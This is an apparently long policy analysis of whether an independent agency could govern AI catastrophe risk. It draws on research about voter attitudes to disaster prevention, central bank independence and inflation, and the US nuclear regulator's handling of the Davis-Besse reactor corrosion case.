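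The trap depends on what voters expect. If they expected honest politicians to spend heavily too, heavy spending would not be evidence of dishonesty, and they would have no reason to punish it. Honest politicians could also spend without being punished if an auditor could show before the election that the money had gone into sound levees.

A minister who blocks an AI model invites similar suspicion, since voters cannot easily tell whether she is stopping a dangerous product or helping a competitor. If she then lifts the block after private talks with the company, as American officials did in 2026, voters have even less evidence for judging her motives.

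### What people say they want

Gilens and colleagues think political scientists have blamed the public too quickly. Healy and Malhotra measured how counties voted, which does not show what individual voters thought of prevention. Gilens and colleagues asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They recruited respondents through a commercial panel to match the population, not by random sampling.

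Respondents were told the difference between prevention and relief and warned that more spending might require higher taxes. When asked which the government should put first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Prevention also had a clear majority among Trump voters, people with little trust in government, and people who saw no need to rely on experts. Prevention's lead was almost as large after respondents read arguments for both sides.

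People may answer such surveys with whatever sounds responsible. But before mentioning the distinction between prevention and relief, the researchers asked people to write down whatever came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief, so many people think of prevention without prompting. Respondents also did not seem to worry much about corruption, rating it as only a fair to good reason to prefer relief, behind several other reasons.

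In the test closest to an election, respondents judged imaginary governors seeking another term. Each respondent compared a governor who had raised spending on prevention with one who had not, and a governor who had raised spending on relief with one who had not. The governors who spent more had "increased taxes and cut other government programs to pay for it". Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. It increased the share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

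This is the opposite of Gailmard and Patty's model, in which voters punish the governor who spends more. But the respondents saw no opponent or campaign advertisements, and the researchers told them the governor's record on disasters, which real voters seldom know.

Gilens and colleagues also examined actual votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with disaster preparedness, 11 of which legislators had put to voters at a general election. Voters passed 82% of those 11, compared with 75% of all proposals that legislators put on general election ballots. One more defeat would have lowered the 82% to 73%, so the comparison shows only that prevention is about as popular as legislators' other proposals. The results do show that voters will approve specific and expensive projects, including $800 million for flood protection in Texas.

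Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent put 48% into preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino wanted to explain why people do not invest more, while Gilens and colleagues cite the same figure as a sign of support for preparedness. It does seem to show support, because preparedness received only about 3% of what the federal government spent on the two between 1985 and 2010.

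Respondents also considered a dam on a river that floods once every ten years. The dam would cut the damage from a flood by about $20 million and cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million, depending on the version a respondent saw. More than 60% supported it. At $14 million, the dam would take about seven years to pay for itself, longer than a governor's term.

Bechtel and Mannino found that having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference to people's willingness to invest in preparedness, whether they relied on respondents' own accounts or on records of damage where respondents lived. Patient people were more willing to invest. People who had just read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion moved about $5 million more into preparedness. This suggests that people could support preventing an AI catastrophe without having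 lived through one. But the information that increased support was an estimate of avoided damage, and nobody can produce a credible one for AI.

### Prevention that nobody notices

The election results and the surveys are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely find out who provided it. Relief arrives after an event that has been in the news for days, while a new drainage channel may get only a paragraph in the local paper.

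If few voters hear about preparedness spending, their approval could be too small to detect in election results. In a county that received $1.59 per person for preparedness, the national average before the 2000 election, Healy and Malhotra's figures are compatible with a gain for the president's party of at most about 0.07 percentage points. If one voter in 50 heard about the spending and those voters became three percentage points more likely to support the incumbent, the total gain would be 0.06 points, which their method could not distinguish from zero. They had no measure of media coverage, so they could not test this explanation.

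One prevention programme may have won votes. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in deciding how to prepare. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in the counties that took part than elsewhere. FEMA had picked the communities, so something else about them may explain the difference. Still, a small programme that involved local people seems to have helped the president's party more than much larger sums spent less visibly.

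Researchers on both sides of the debate cite the same Californian vote. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californians approved Proposition 1E, which authorised the state to borrow about $4 billion for flood defences. Gilens and colleagues note that a poll two weeks earlier found about 60% support, so people voted much as they had said they would. Healy and Malhotra point out that engineers had been warning about the levees for some time and that supporters' argument on the ballot began with Katrina. They doubt that public attention to flood risk lasts after a disaster. Late in 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, 2% of voters there called flood protection the top concern.

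In the newer surveys, support for spending more on prevention also fell as Covid receded, by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023. That was about twice the drop in support for relief. Most respondents still put prevention first.

Politicians may be mistaken about voters as well. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, ran a national survey experiment on state legislators and the public. Members of the public who were told what their state spent and how much damage it had suffered wanted, on average, about six times the current spending on both preparedness and relief. But legislators typically believed that voters cared more about relief, and were more willing to spend on it, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Gilens and colleagues cite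 a similar result from Canada, where local politicians who thought voters looked beyond the short term were more likely to support long-term investment.

If this is right, politicians neglect prevention partly because they wrongly fear that voters will punish them for it. This mistake can last for decades, because politicians who never campaign on prevention never learn how voters would respond.

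Voters who undervalue prevention may also have nobody to correct them. *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, suggests that the lack of generally recognised experts on disaster preparedness is part of the problem. Mendelberg replied that such experts do exist, for instance at FEMA. They are not well known, though, so a public AI agency with a recognisable head might help even if a minister could dismiss her.

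### Politicians who can afford to lose votes

The clearest evidence that voters actually punish prevention comes from research on Congress. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* (Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, 2019) found a lasting change in the bills that members of Congress promoted after hurricanes, and those members then did worse at the following elections. Most of the change came from members with safe seats, long experience or a strong record on the environment. The paper concludes that only politicians with enough electoral strength or conviction will promote policies with early costs and late benefits.

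A safe seat is a kind of independence, so this finding supports the idea that officials with less to fear from elections do more about distant dangers. Two things weaken the lesson for AI. First, the policies concerned climate change, which Gilens and colleagues describe as one of the most polarised issues in American politics, and opposition to them may not extend to other kinds of prevention. Second, conviction mattered as well as electoral safety, and a law that gives an official a secure job cannot make her care about the danger.

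Some American states elect their electricity price regulators and others appoint them, which allows a more direct comparison between officials who face voters and officials who do not. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, found that states with elected regulators were more favourable to consumers. Their data cover 40 states that kept the same system throughout the study period, which began in the 1960s. In a survey of this research, Besley reports that telephone rates were also lower where voters chose the regulators. When California switched from appointing its insurance commissioner to electing one, the market value of life insurers doing business there fell sharply.

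Besley and Coate's explanation is that general elections bundle many issues together. Voters choosing a governor care much more about taxes, schools and crime than about electricity prices, so a governor loses little support by appointing a regulator the utilities like. When voters elect the regulator directly, regulation is the only issue they have to consider.

Low prices are not always good for the public in the long run. An elected regulator may keep them low by resisting industry lobbyists or by holding back money for sturdier power lines, and prices alone don't show which. The appointed regulators in this research aren't independent of politics, since many owe their jobs to a governor who faces elections. The research is more useful for what it suggests about bundling, where a single vote covers many issues. A large majority could want strict AI rules, but if hardly anyone voted on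 that basis, a government could safely ignore them.

### AI in the 2026 elections

American opinion on AI fits this description fairly well. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). These questions covered worry and speed but did not ask people to give anything up. Bechtel and Mannino's dam question, which states costs and odds, would be a better model for a poll on AI safety.

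Candidates of both parties talked about AI in the November 2026 midterm elections, but according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), they campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that they blamed on data centres. Voters can already see all of these problems. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, while those in favour of AI safety did well.

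Voters were much more decisive when AI's effects were on the ballot as a separate issue. They sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Besley and Coate's argument would predict this, although noise, water and electricity bills are easier to vote on than the chance of a catastrophe.

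None of this evidence suggests that voters would punish a government for being careful about AI. But few people had yet lost a product they relied on because of a safety rule, and opinion could shift quickly once they did.

### Insulation or better information

Given the surveys, the least convincing diagnosis is that voters want relief and do not care about prevention. If that were true, insulating agencies from electoral pressure would be the obvious remedy, since publicity would not make voters want prevention.

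If the problem is that voters cannot judge a politician's motives, they need a way to check them. The government could publish its testers' findings before the minister announces a decision, or let an outside auditor examine the tests. An independent agency could also do this, but its openness would matter more than its officials' job security. A secretive agency with 14-year terms would leave voters just as suspicious.

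If voters approve of prevention but never hear about it, or if politicians misjudge what voters want, the inexpensive remedies should come first, including polls that tell people what safety would cost, incident reports that name the company involved, and an annual statement of which warnings ministers acted on. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment in which local officials who learned that a newspaper had covered a flood caused by failed infrastructure became more willing to support repairs that needed a large tax rise. Making an agency independent could even do harm in these cases, because voters cannot reward officials they do not elect and a minister who has given the job away cannot claim credit for it. No politician would then have much reason to defend the agency's budget.

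The case for insulation remains stronger for decisions to withdraw a profitable model. Research on flood defences offers little evidence about such decisions, because few people lose large sums when a town builds a levee. The pressure on the minister would come mainly from the company, its investors and its customers. Gilens and colleagues suspect that officials often respond more to small, vocal groups than to their constituents as a whole. Protecting an agency's head from dismissal would not stop those groups from lobbying her.

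## Statistical evidence on central bank independence

Central banks are the only independent agencies that researchers can compare across most of the world over half a century. Almost every country has one and publishes an inflation rate, and governments have rewritten central bank laws hundreds of times. If taking a decision away from politicians improves it, the improvement should be easiest to detect in central banking.

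### Scoring a central bank's law

Cukierman and colleagues scored the clauses of each central bank's law from 0 to 1 and combined the scores into an index. Limits on lending to the government carry half the weight, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money. The rules for appointing and dismissing the governor carry 20%, and the remaining 30% covers who makes policy and which goals the law sets.

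Limits on lending to the government make up half of the index. A bank would score 0.5 if nobody could dismiss its governor, it set policy alone, and stable prices were its only goal, but it had to lend the government whatever it asked for. A bank that could lend the government nothing but took orders on everything else would also score 0.5. An AI agency doesn't lend money, so half of what the index measures has no direct counterpart in AI policy. Some of the link between high scores and low inflation may come from the limits on lending rather than the governor's job security.

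Scoring laws also takes judgement. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) cites a comparison of this index with its main early rival. The two indices share nine criteria, and in the 17 countries both cover, nearly a third of the scores on those criteria depended on how the coder read the law.

Newer datasets cover far more countries and years. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2025) applies the same index to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 and identifies 441 laws that changed a central bank's independence. Garriga points out that earlier datasets tended to omit developing countries with less independent banks, so they may have overstated how common independence was. Romelli's *Data on Central Bank Independence* scores 155 central banks on 42 criteria, with some records going back to 1923. Romelli counts 35 reforms since 2016 that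 raised legal independence and 7 that lowered it, as reported by IMFS (2026).

Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor were a better predictor of inflation. But low turnover doesn't always indicate independence, since a governor who does whatever ministers want may keep the job for twenty years. High inflation can also lead to a governor's dismissal, so turnover may be a result of inflation as well as a cause.

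Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, sorted 132 changes of governor in 28 countries between 2000 and 2024 by motive. All three read the news coverage of every doubtful case. They judged 38% of the changes to be politically motivated (48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies). In India, for two decades, every governor had received a two-year extension after a three-year term. Raghuram Rajan left in 2016 after his first three years, following weeks of public attacks. An index of central bank laws would not record this.

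Forecasters expected long-term inflation to exceed the official target by about one percentage point in countries where most changes of governor were political, and by more than two where nearly all were. Legal independence had no similar relationship with expected inflation. For AI, this suggests that researchers should judge an agency by how its heads are replaced in practice, which nobody can know when the legislature passes the law.

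### Low inflation without slower growth

The best-known result comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared 16 rich countries. Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged roughly 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and roughly 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Growth, unemployment and inflation-adjusted interest rates hardly varied with independence.

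Independence therefore appeared to have no downside, as the inflation models predict. An AI agency could not promise the same. If it blocks a useful model, would-be users lose its benefits, so the agency has to be right about the danger often enough to make up for those losses.

Sixteen countries are a small sample, but many studies followed. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 of them in a meta-regression, a method for explaining why studies' estimates differ by treating each estimate as one data point. They found significant publication bias, meaning that journals and authors were more likely to publish results that fitted the theory. After allowing for this, they still found a real link between independence and lower inflation. The choice of independence index did not explain why studies disagreed.

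Countries with independent central banks may have low inflation for other reasons, so recent studies compare the same country before and after a reform. One such study, by the European Central Bank, covers reforms in 155 countries over 50 years (reported in Cyprus Mail, *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability*, 2026). Eijffinger and de Haan conclude in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (2026) that most recent studies of changes in the law link more independence to lower inflation.

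### Other explanations for low inflation

Governments do not adopt central bank independence laws at random, so even before-and-after comparisons leave room for doubt. The early studies also mixed years of fixed and floating exchange rates, a problem raised in the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*. Until the early 1970s, most rich countries tied their currencies to the dollar, and a central bank defending a fixed exchange rate has little freedom to choose its inflation rate, whatever the law says.

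The economist Adam Posen made a more basic objection in papers from 1993 and 1995. Banks and other lenders lose money when inflation is higher than they expected. Posen argued that where they are politically strong, they get both low inflation and a law that protects the central bank, so the two occur together without the law causing the low inflation. He estimated the strength of this opposition to inflation from features such as how a country organises its banks, whether it is a federation and how many parties compete for power. Once he controlled for it, legal independence had no clear effect on inflation.

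In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared countries' inflation rates from 1973 to 1994. After they controlled for factors including openness to trade, need for tax revenue and past inflation, central bank independence explained little of the difference. Their study mostly compares countries with one another, so it cannot rule out an effect within a country that changes its law, but it casts doubt on the simple scatterplots of the early 1990s.

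If Posen is right, an AI safety agency would need an organised group that loses money when the agency is weak, as central banks have in bondholders. The best-organised groups with money in AI, developers and their investors, usually gain when a model is released sooner.

Acemoglu and colleagues accept that central bank reform can work and ask where it does. They studied 52 countries, mostly rich, Latin American or Asian, and recorded the year of each country's main reform. Across the whole sample, they estimated that reform lowered inflation from 58% to 49%, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Hyperinflations raise those averages. Starting from the median inflation rate of 8%, the estimated fall is about 4 percentage points.

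The researchers then grouped countries by how tightly the constitution limits the head of government. Among countries that reformed, those with moderate limits saw inflation fall by about 24 points from the 58% average. Countries with strong limits saw no effect. Countries with weak limits mostly saw none either, though some estimates suggest a smaller fall in the long run.

They explain this by how strongly politicians were already checked before the reform. Where checks are strong, as in Britain in the 1990s, inflation tends to be low already. Where there are almost none, politicians can ignore a law making the central bank independent. Zimbabwe passed such a law in 1995, giving its central bank a separate budget and making control of inflation its only goal, and hyperinflation followed about a decade later.

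Acemoglu and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as proof of causation. Governments often adopt independence as part of a larger campaign against inflation. Argentina, for example, tied its currency to the dollar shortly before it reformed its central bank.

The result is awkward for AI because the leading developers are in the United States, where the constitution limits the president, and China, which the study puts in the group with weak limits. A legally independent Chinese agency would probably not bind the leadership. The American case is less clear. Strong checks seem to have kept inflation down in rich democracies because voters notice high prices and punish governments for them. Voters do not notice a small rise in the chance of a disaster, so an independent agency might add more in AI than an independent central bank did in countries like Britain.

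The study also found signs of a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one tool use another for the same purpose. After Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991, inflation fell and government spending rose. In the 1970s, a Colombian government had used cheap central bank credit to win support. In the mid-1990s, President Ernesto Samper, in trouble because drug traffickers had financed his campaign, gave large pay rises to teachers and other public employees. The evidence on spending is weaker than on inflation, but the pattern is plausible for AI too. A government that could no longer approve a model for public sale might still buy it for the army, subsidise its developer or exempt its own agencies from the rules.

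### The Bank of England in May 1997

Britain provides a cleaner test because the change was sudden and investors could respond the same day. On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won a general election, the new government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The Independent quoted the chancellor, Gordon Brown, as saying that people increasingly thought "short-term political considerations" had dominated interest rate decisions.

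The British government sells ordinary bonds and index-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. The gap between their yields, say 7.5% and 3.5%, is roughly the inflation that investors expect, plus a little extra for the risk that they are wrong. Spiegel, in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, used this gap to estimate the effect of announcing Bank of England independence. On the longest bonds, expected inflation fell by 0.34 percentage points a year within a day and by 0.60 within two weeks. Over 20 years, a fall of 0.34 points a year would leave prices about 6% lower than investors had previously expected.

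Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992. Beechey found that long-run inflation expectations drifted down slowly over the next five years, but that the extra return investors demanded for inflation risk dropped abruptly only when the Bank of England gained independence, a year before the law formalizing it took effect. This fits the theory of commitment quite well, since announcing a target helped somewhat, but handing the decision to someone else had an immediate effect.

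The Bank of England's independence is still one event in one country. Investors may have feared inflation from a Labour government more than from most, which would have given this government a lot of credibility to gain. Inflation averaged 2% over the Bank's first 25 years of independence, according to the Economics Observatory (2022), but many other rich countries also had low inflation for most of that time, so the average is weaker evidence than the market's reaction on the day.

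### Pressure and dismissals

Researchers can also study what happens when politicians pressure a central bank without changing the law that governs it. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, went through the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials, which lasted 53 minutes on average. Richard Nixon had 160 of them, and Bill Clinton had 6 in eight years.

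A president may call the head of the central bank for advice in a recession, so contact alone doesn't show pressure. Drechsel therefore relied on an episode in which historians know the president's motive well. Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election, and in each of the last two quarters of 1971 he had 17 contacts with Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve's chairman. Burns, a friend and fellow Republican, reportedly gave in to the pressure.

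Drechsel used a statistical model in which contacts, interest rates, prices and output in each quarter depend partly on their past values. He looked for sudden changes, unexplained by those past values, that raised contacts and prices and lowered interest rates. He also required that such a change be the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971. He assumes that prices rise at first, so the initial rise is not a finding, but its size and duration are.

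Ten extra contacts between the president and Fed officials in a quarter were associated with interest rates about one point lower and a price level about 4% higher several years later. Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7% over ten years. Output and unemployment did not clearly improve, so a president who gets lower rates may gain nothing from them. Pressure also raised expected inflation more than an ordinary interest rate cut did. Drechsel thinks one reason is that the public can see the pressure, and the estimated effect on prices is larger when he adds newspaper coverage of it to the model.

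Nixon also broke the dollar's link to gold in 1971, which could have raised prices by itself. To check, Drechsel ran the model without the data on contacts, looking only for some inflationary event in 1971, and found a much shorter rise in prices. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s produced results similar to the main ones. Even so, the estimates depend heavily on one president.

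Bolhuis and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern abroad. After the announcement of a politically motivated change of governor, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose, but growth also rose for a while, so politicians may have got some of the boost they wanted. Long-term inflation expectations rose by up to a percentage point when the new governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government, but barely moved otherwise. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a politician can weaken an agency by choosing its next head. An AI agency led by someone who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe might enforce very little, even without political pressure.

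Turkey is the most dramatic recent case. Acemoglu and colleagues list it among the countries where inflation fell sharply around the time of central bank reform. Two decades later President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who holds that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The third, Naci Ağbal, lost his job two days after raising the main interest rate from 17% to 19%. When markets reopened the following Monday, the lira fell by as much as 15% against the dollar. Ağbal's successor cut the rate to 14% by the end of the year, and official inflation rose from about 16% in March 2021 to more than 85% in October 2022. Energy prices also rose worldwide in this period, but few other countries had inflation as high.

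Investors reacted badly on the first day of trading, but Erdoğan changed course only after he won re-election in 2023. Everybody can see a quick market reaction as a warning, but it does not force a determined government to stop.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's attacks on the Federal Reserve have provided another test. ProMarket reports that his earlier criticism changed what investors expected the Federal Reserve to do. By February 2026, *Central banks must be neither under control nor out of control* (Job-Bazille 2026) described an institutional crisis in which Trump repeatedly attacked the chairman, Jerome Powell, to influence interest rates for political ends.

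On 21 April 2025, after Trump attacked Powell on social media, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by about 2.4%, and the dollar and long-term government bonds fell too. Investors usually buy government bonds when shares fall, so this suggests that some were worried about the government itself. Shares recovered the next day, partly before Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. Trump had also just announced large tariffs, and nobody can cleanly separate their effect from that of the attack on Powell. In July, reports that he was about to fire Powell pushed down the dollar and long-term bonds, and most of the move reversed within about an hour of his denial.

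Markets reacted much less in August 2025, when Trump announced that he was removing Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, which led to Trump v. Cook. Investors may have concluded that independence mattered less than they had thought. They may instead have expected the courts to protect her, in which case the calm was a sign that the legal safeguard was working. It is unclear from prices alone which explanation is right.

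Inflation figures from 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about the effect of political pressure either. Tariffs raised some prices directly, and by Drechsel's estimates most of the price increase from such pressure takes years to arrive.

### Banking crises

Inflation is a routine problem for central banks. Their closest equivalent to a catastrophe is a banking crisis, and there is less evidence that independence helps with banking crises than with inflation.

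In *Central Bank Independence and Financial Instability* (2009), Klomp and de Haan combined many indicators of financial trouble into one measure and found less instability where central banks were more independent. In *Central Bank Independence and Systemic Risk* (2022), Andrieș, Podpiera and Sprincean found that individual banks contributed less to the risk of a system-wide collapse in countries with more independent central banks. They estimated that risk largely from share prices. Both papers therefore measure signs of fragility, and a country can show few of them for years before a crash.

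Garriga, reviewing the wider debate, says there was no clear evidence that independence is an effective tool for financial stability. The central banks of the United States, Britain and the euro area were all independent when the crisis of 2007 to 2009 began. The British government had taken bank supervision away from the Bank of England at about the time it granted independence, so the Bank could set interest rates freely but did not supervise lenders. A central bank that answers only for inflation also has reason to concentrate on inflation. A theoretical paper by Helge Berger and Friedrich Kißmer, which Garriga cites, suggests that a more independent central bank may be less willing to raise interest rates early to head off a crisis.

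Statistics may never show whether independent agencies reduce the risk of an event as rare as an AI catastrophe. Suppose an agency halves the annual risk in its country from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 4,700 years of records from countries with an agency and another 4,700 from countries without one. Garriga's dataset, which covers nearly every country for more than half a century, contains only 8,546 yearly scores. The calculation assumes that disasters in different countries are unrelated, which is unlikely if everyone uses the same few AI models.

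### Signals that an AI agency would lack

When the Bank of England became independent, bond traders could act on their view of the change the same day, and anyone could see that view in bond prices. No existing price shows investors' views on AI safety in this way. Shares in AI developers would be a poor measure, because they would probably rise if a government weakened a safety agency and so allowed earlier sales. Ordinary government bonds would not help either, because many other things affect their prices and an investor cannot collect on a bet that civilisation will collapse.

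A catastrophe bond for AI might come closer. Insurers already sell such bonds for natural disasters. Buyers earn extra interest but lose their money if, for example, a hurricane of a stated strength hits Florida. If investors put the annual chance of a defined AI disaster at 1%, the bond would have to pay at least one percentage point of extra interest. A reform that halved the risk would cut that by about half a point, similar to the British move in 1997. If the risk were instead a 1 in 1,000 chance spread over three years, like that of the invented model in the case for an AI agency, the extra interest would be about 0.03 points, too small to distinguish from ordinary trading fluctuations. Such bonds could work only for disasters that are fairly likely and small enough for the market to survive.

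The closest equivalent to bondholders might be companies that would pay for the damage AI causes. Cyber insurers, banks and hospitals lose money when criminals use AI for hacking, so they have reason to defend an agency that is strict about it. They have less reason to defend the agency's work on loss of control, because the harm would fall on everyone and no single company would gain much by lobbying to prevent it. This makes capture by developers more likely than capture by the financial sector was in Posen's account, and the agency would need other supporters, perhaps campaign groups or the security services.

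Drechsel's method is easier to apply to AI agencies than the market signals are. He could study pressure on the Federal Reserve because a White House archivist recorded whom the president met and for how long, but outsiders had to wait years for many of those records. An AI law could require ministers and the agency's head to publish, within a month, every contact about a pending decision. It could also require a government that replaces the agency's head to give written reasons, so later researchers would not have to guess the motive from newspapers.

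## The record of nuclear and banking regulators on rare disasters

Reactor meltdowns and banking collapses are rare and expensive, and much of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. The closest precedents for an independent AI agency are the nuclear and banking regulators in the United States and Britain, where officials with some protection from politicians have had the job of preventing these disasters for decades.

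The record is hard to judge, even for nuclear power, where the statistics are best. About half the fuel melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. American power reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without another meltdown. If the true chance of severe core damage were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is the regulator's target, the probability of a record this clean would be 64%. It would be 41% if the true chance were twice the target, and about 11% if it were five times the target. The clean record therefore makes it unlikely that the regulator is very bad, but is not enough to tell whether it is good or mediocre.

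Near misses are more common than disasters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, counts "precursors", events or faults that add at least about one in a million to the chance of core damage. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 between 2015 and 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the combined risk, so one more severe event could have raised that risk substantially. Failures of emergency diesel generators, which keep a reactor cool in a power cut, matched their record high of 16 in three years.

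Hunter takes the lack of an upward trend as a sign that the NRC's oversight works. That may be right, but plant owners could have improved without the oversight, and the NRC calculates these risks with models that leave out dangers nobody has thought of. Official inquiries go deeper, but governments usually order them after something has gone wrong, so they show in detail how regulators fail and reveal little about how often they succeed.

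### Putting a number on a meltdown

The president appoints and the Senate confirms the NRC's five members, and fees from plant owners pay for most of its budget. The NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. Under these goals, as a 2025 NRC history of accident rules describes them, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. In 1986, Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allows an extra risk of about 1 in 2 million a year.

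Nobody can observe a risk that small, so engineers work with the frequency of core damage, for which the target is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If today's 95 American reactors all only just met that target, the country would have a core-damage accident about once a century. The NRC meant its safety goals to guide general rules, not decisions about particular licences.

The main tool for estimating these frequencies is probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the ways an accident could begin, estimate how often each would happen, and multiply by the chance that the safety systems then fail. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that sequence adds 1 in 100,000 a year to the plant's estimated accident frequency. The total is the sum over all sequences. Engineers have decades of data on pipes and pumps for this calculation, but nobody has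 comparable failure rates for advanced AI.

The NRC's "backfit" rule also restricts new requirements for existing plants, which must substantially increase safety and be worth their cost. Suppose a repair would cut the annual chance of a $100 billion accident from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000 at a plant with 20 years left to run. Over those 20 years, the repair would prevent an expected $20 million in damage, so the NRC could not require it if it cost $30 million. If engineers had underestimated both probabilities tenfold, the repair would prevent an expected $200 million in damage.

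The cost test has an exception for measures necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, where the law bars the NRC from considering cost. No formula defines what is adequate, so the commissioners' judgement on that point can settle whether the cost test applies.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the six-inch steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The fullest account of how this happened is *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

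*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, records that the industry had already considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and judged it unlikely because someone would notice the leak first, and the NRC agreed.

There were many signs of a leak at Davis-Besse. Acid deposits forced the owner, FirstEnergy, to clean the reactor building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although they had seldom needed cleaning before. The deposits also clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times. The unexplained loss of cooling water rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. This was far below the NRC's limit of 1 gallon, but FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak that caused the hole had been only 0.025 gallons a minute.

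A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one of the NRC's resident inspectors photographs of rust on the lid. The inspector did not remember them, and said he would not have thought them important at the time. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer and so inspected Davis-Besse less. From April 2000, when the NRC began grading plants by colour, Davis-Besse received only green, the best grade.

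Most of the later argument was about a decision on a related problem. Early in 2001, a South Carolina plant found cracks running around the tubes that pass through the reactor lid. A tube that cracked all the way round could shoot out and leave a hole in the lid. In August the NRC asked plants at high risk to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy asked to wait until its planned refuelling stop at the end of March 2002.

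NRC staff concluded in September that Davis-Besse met only one of five safety principles, and in November they sent the commissioners a draft order to shut down the plant. The NRC then asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day the company offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a tube failed. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official described the measures as "window dressing", and the NRC later learned that the operator would have other duties.

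The NRC estimated the risk of the delay by multiplying the yearly chance that a tube would fail and open a hole, 1 in 50, by the chance that this would damage the core, 1 in 370. The result was 1 in 18,500 a year, or about 1 in 200,000 for the seven extra weeks. The NRC's guidance generally ruled out licence changes that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk of core damage, so the estimate was about five times the limit. Officials accepted it because the situation was temporary. GAO's consultants found that the calculation ignored corrosion, and that a realistic margin of error would have made the estimate nearly useless.

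The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had let FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant keep running "in large part" to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC seemed to require absolute proof of danger before shutting down a plant. GAO called this a Catch-22, since the NRC could get that proof only by shutting the plant down and inspecting it. In its first 28 years, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep.

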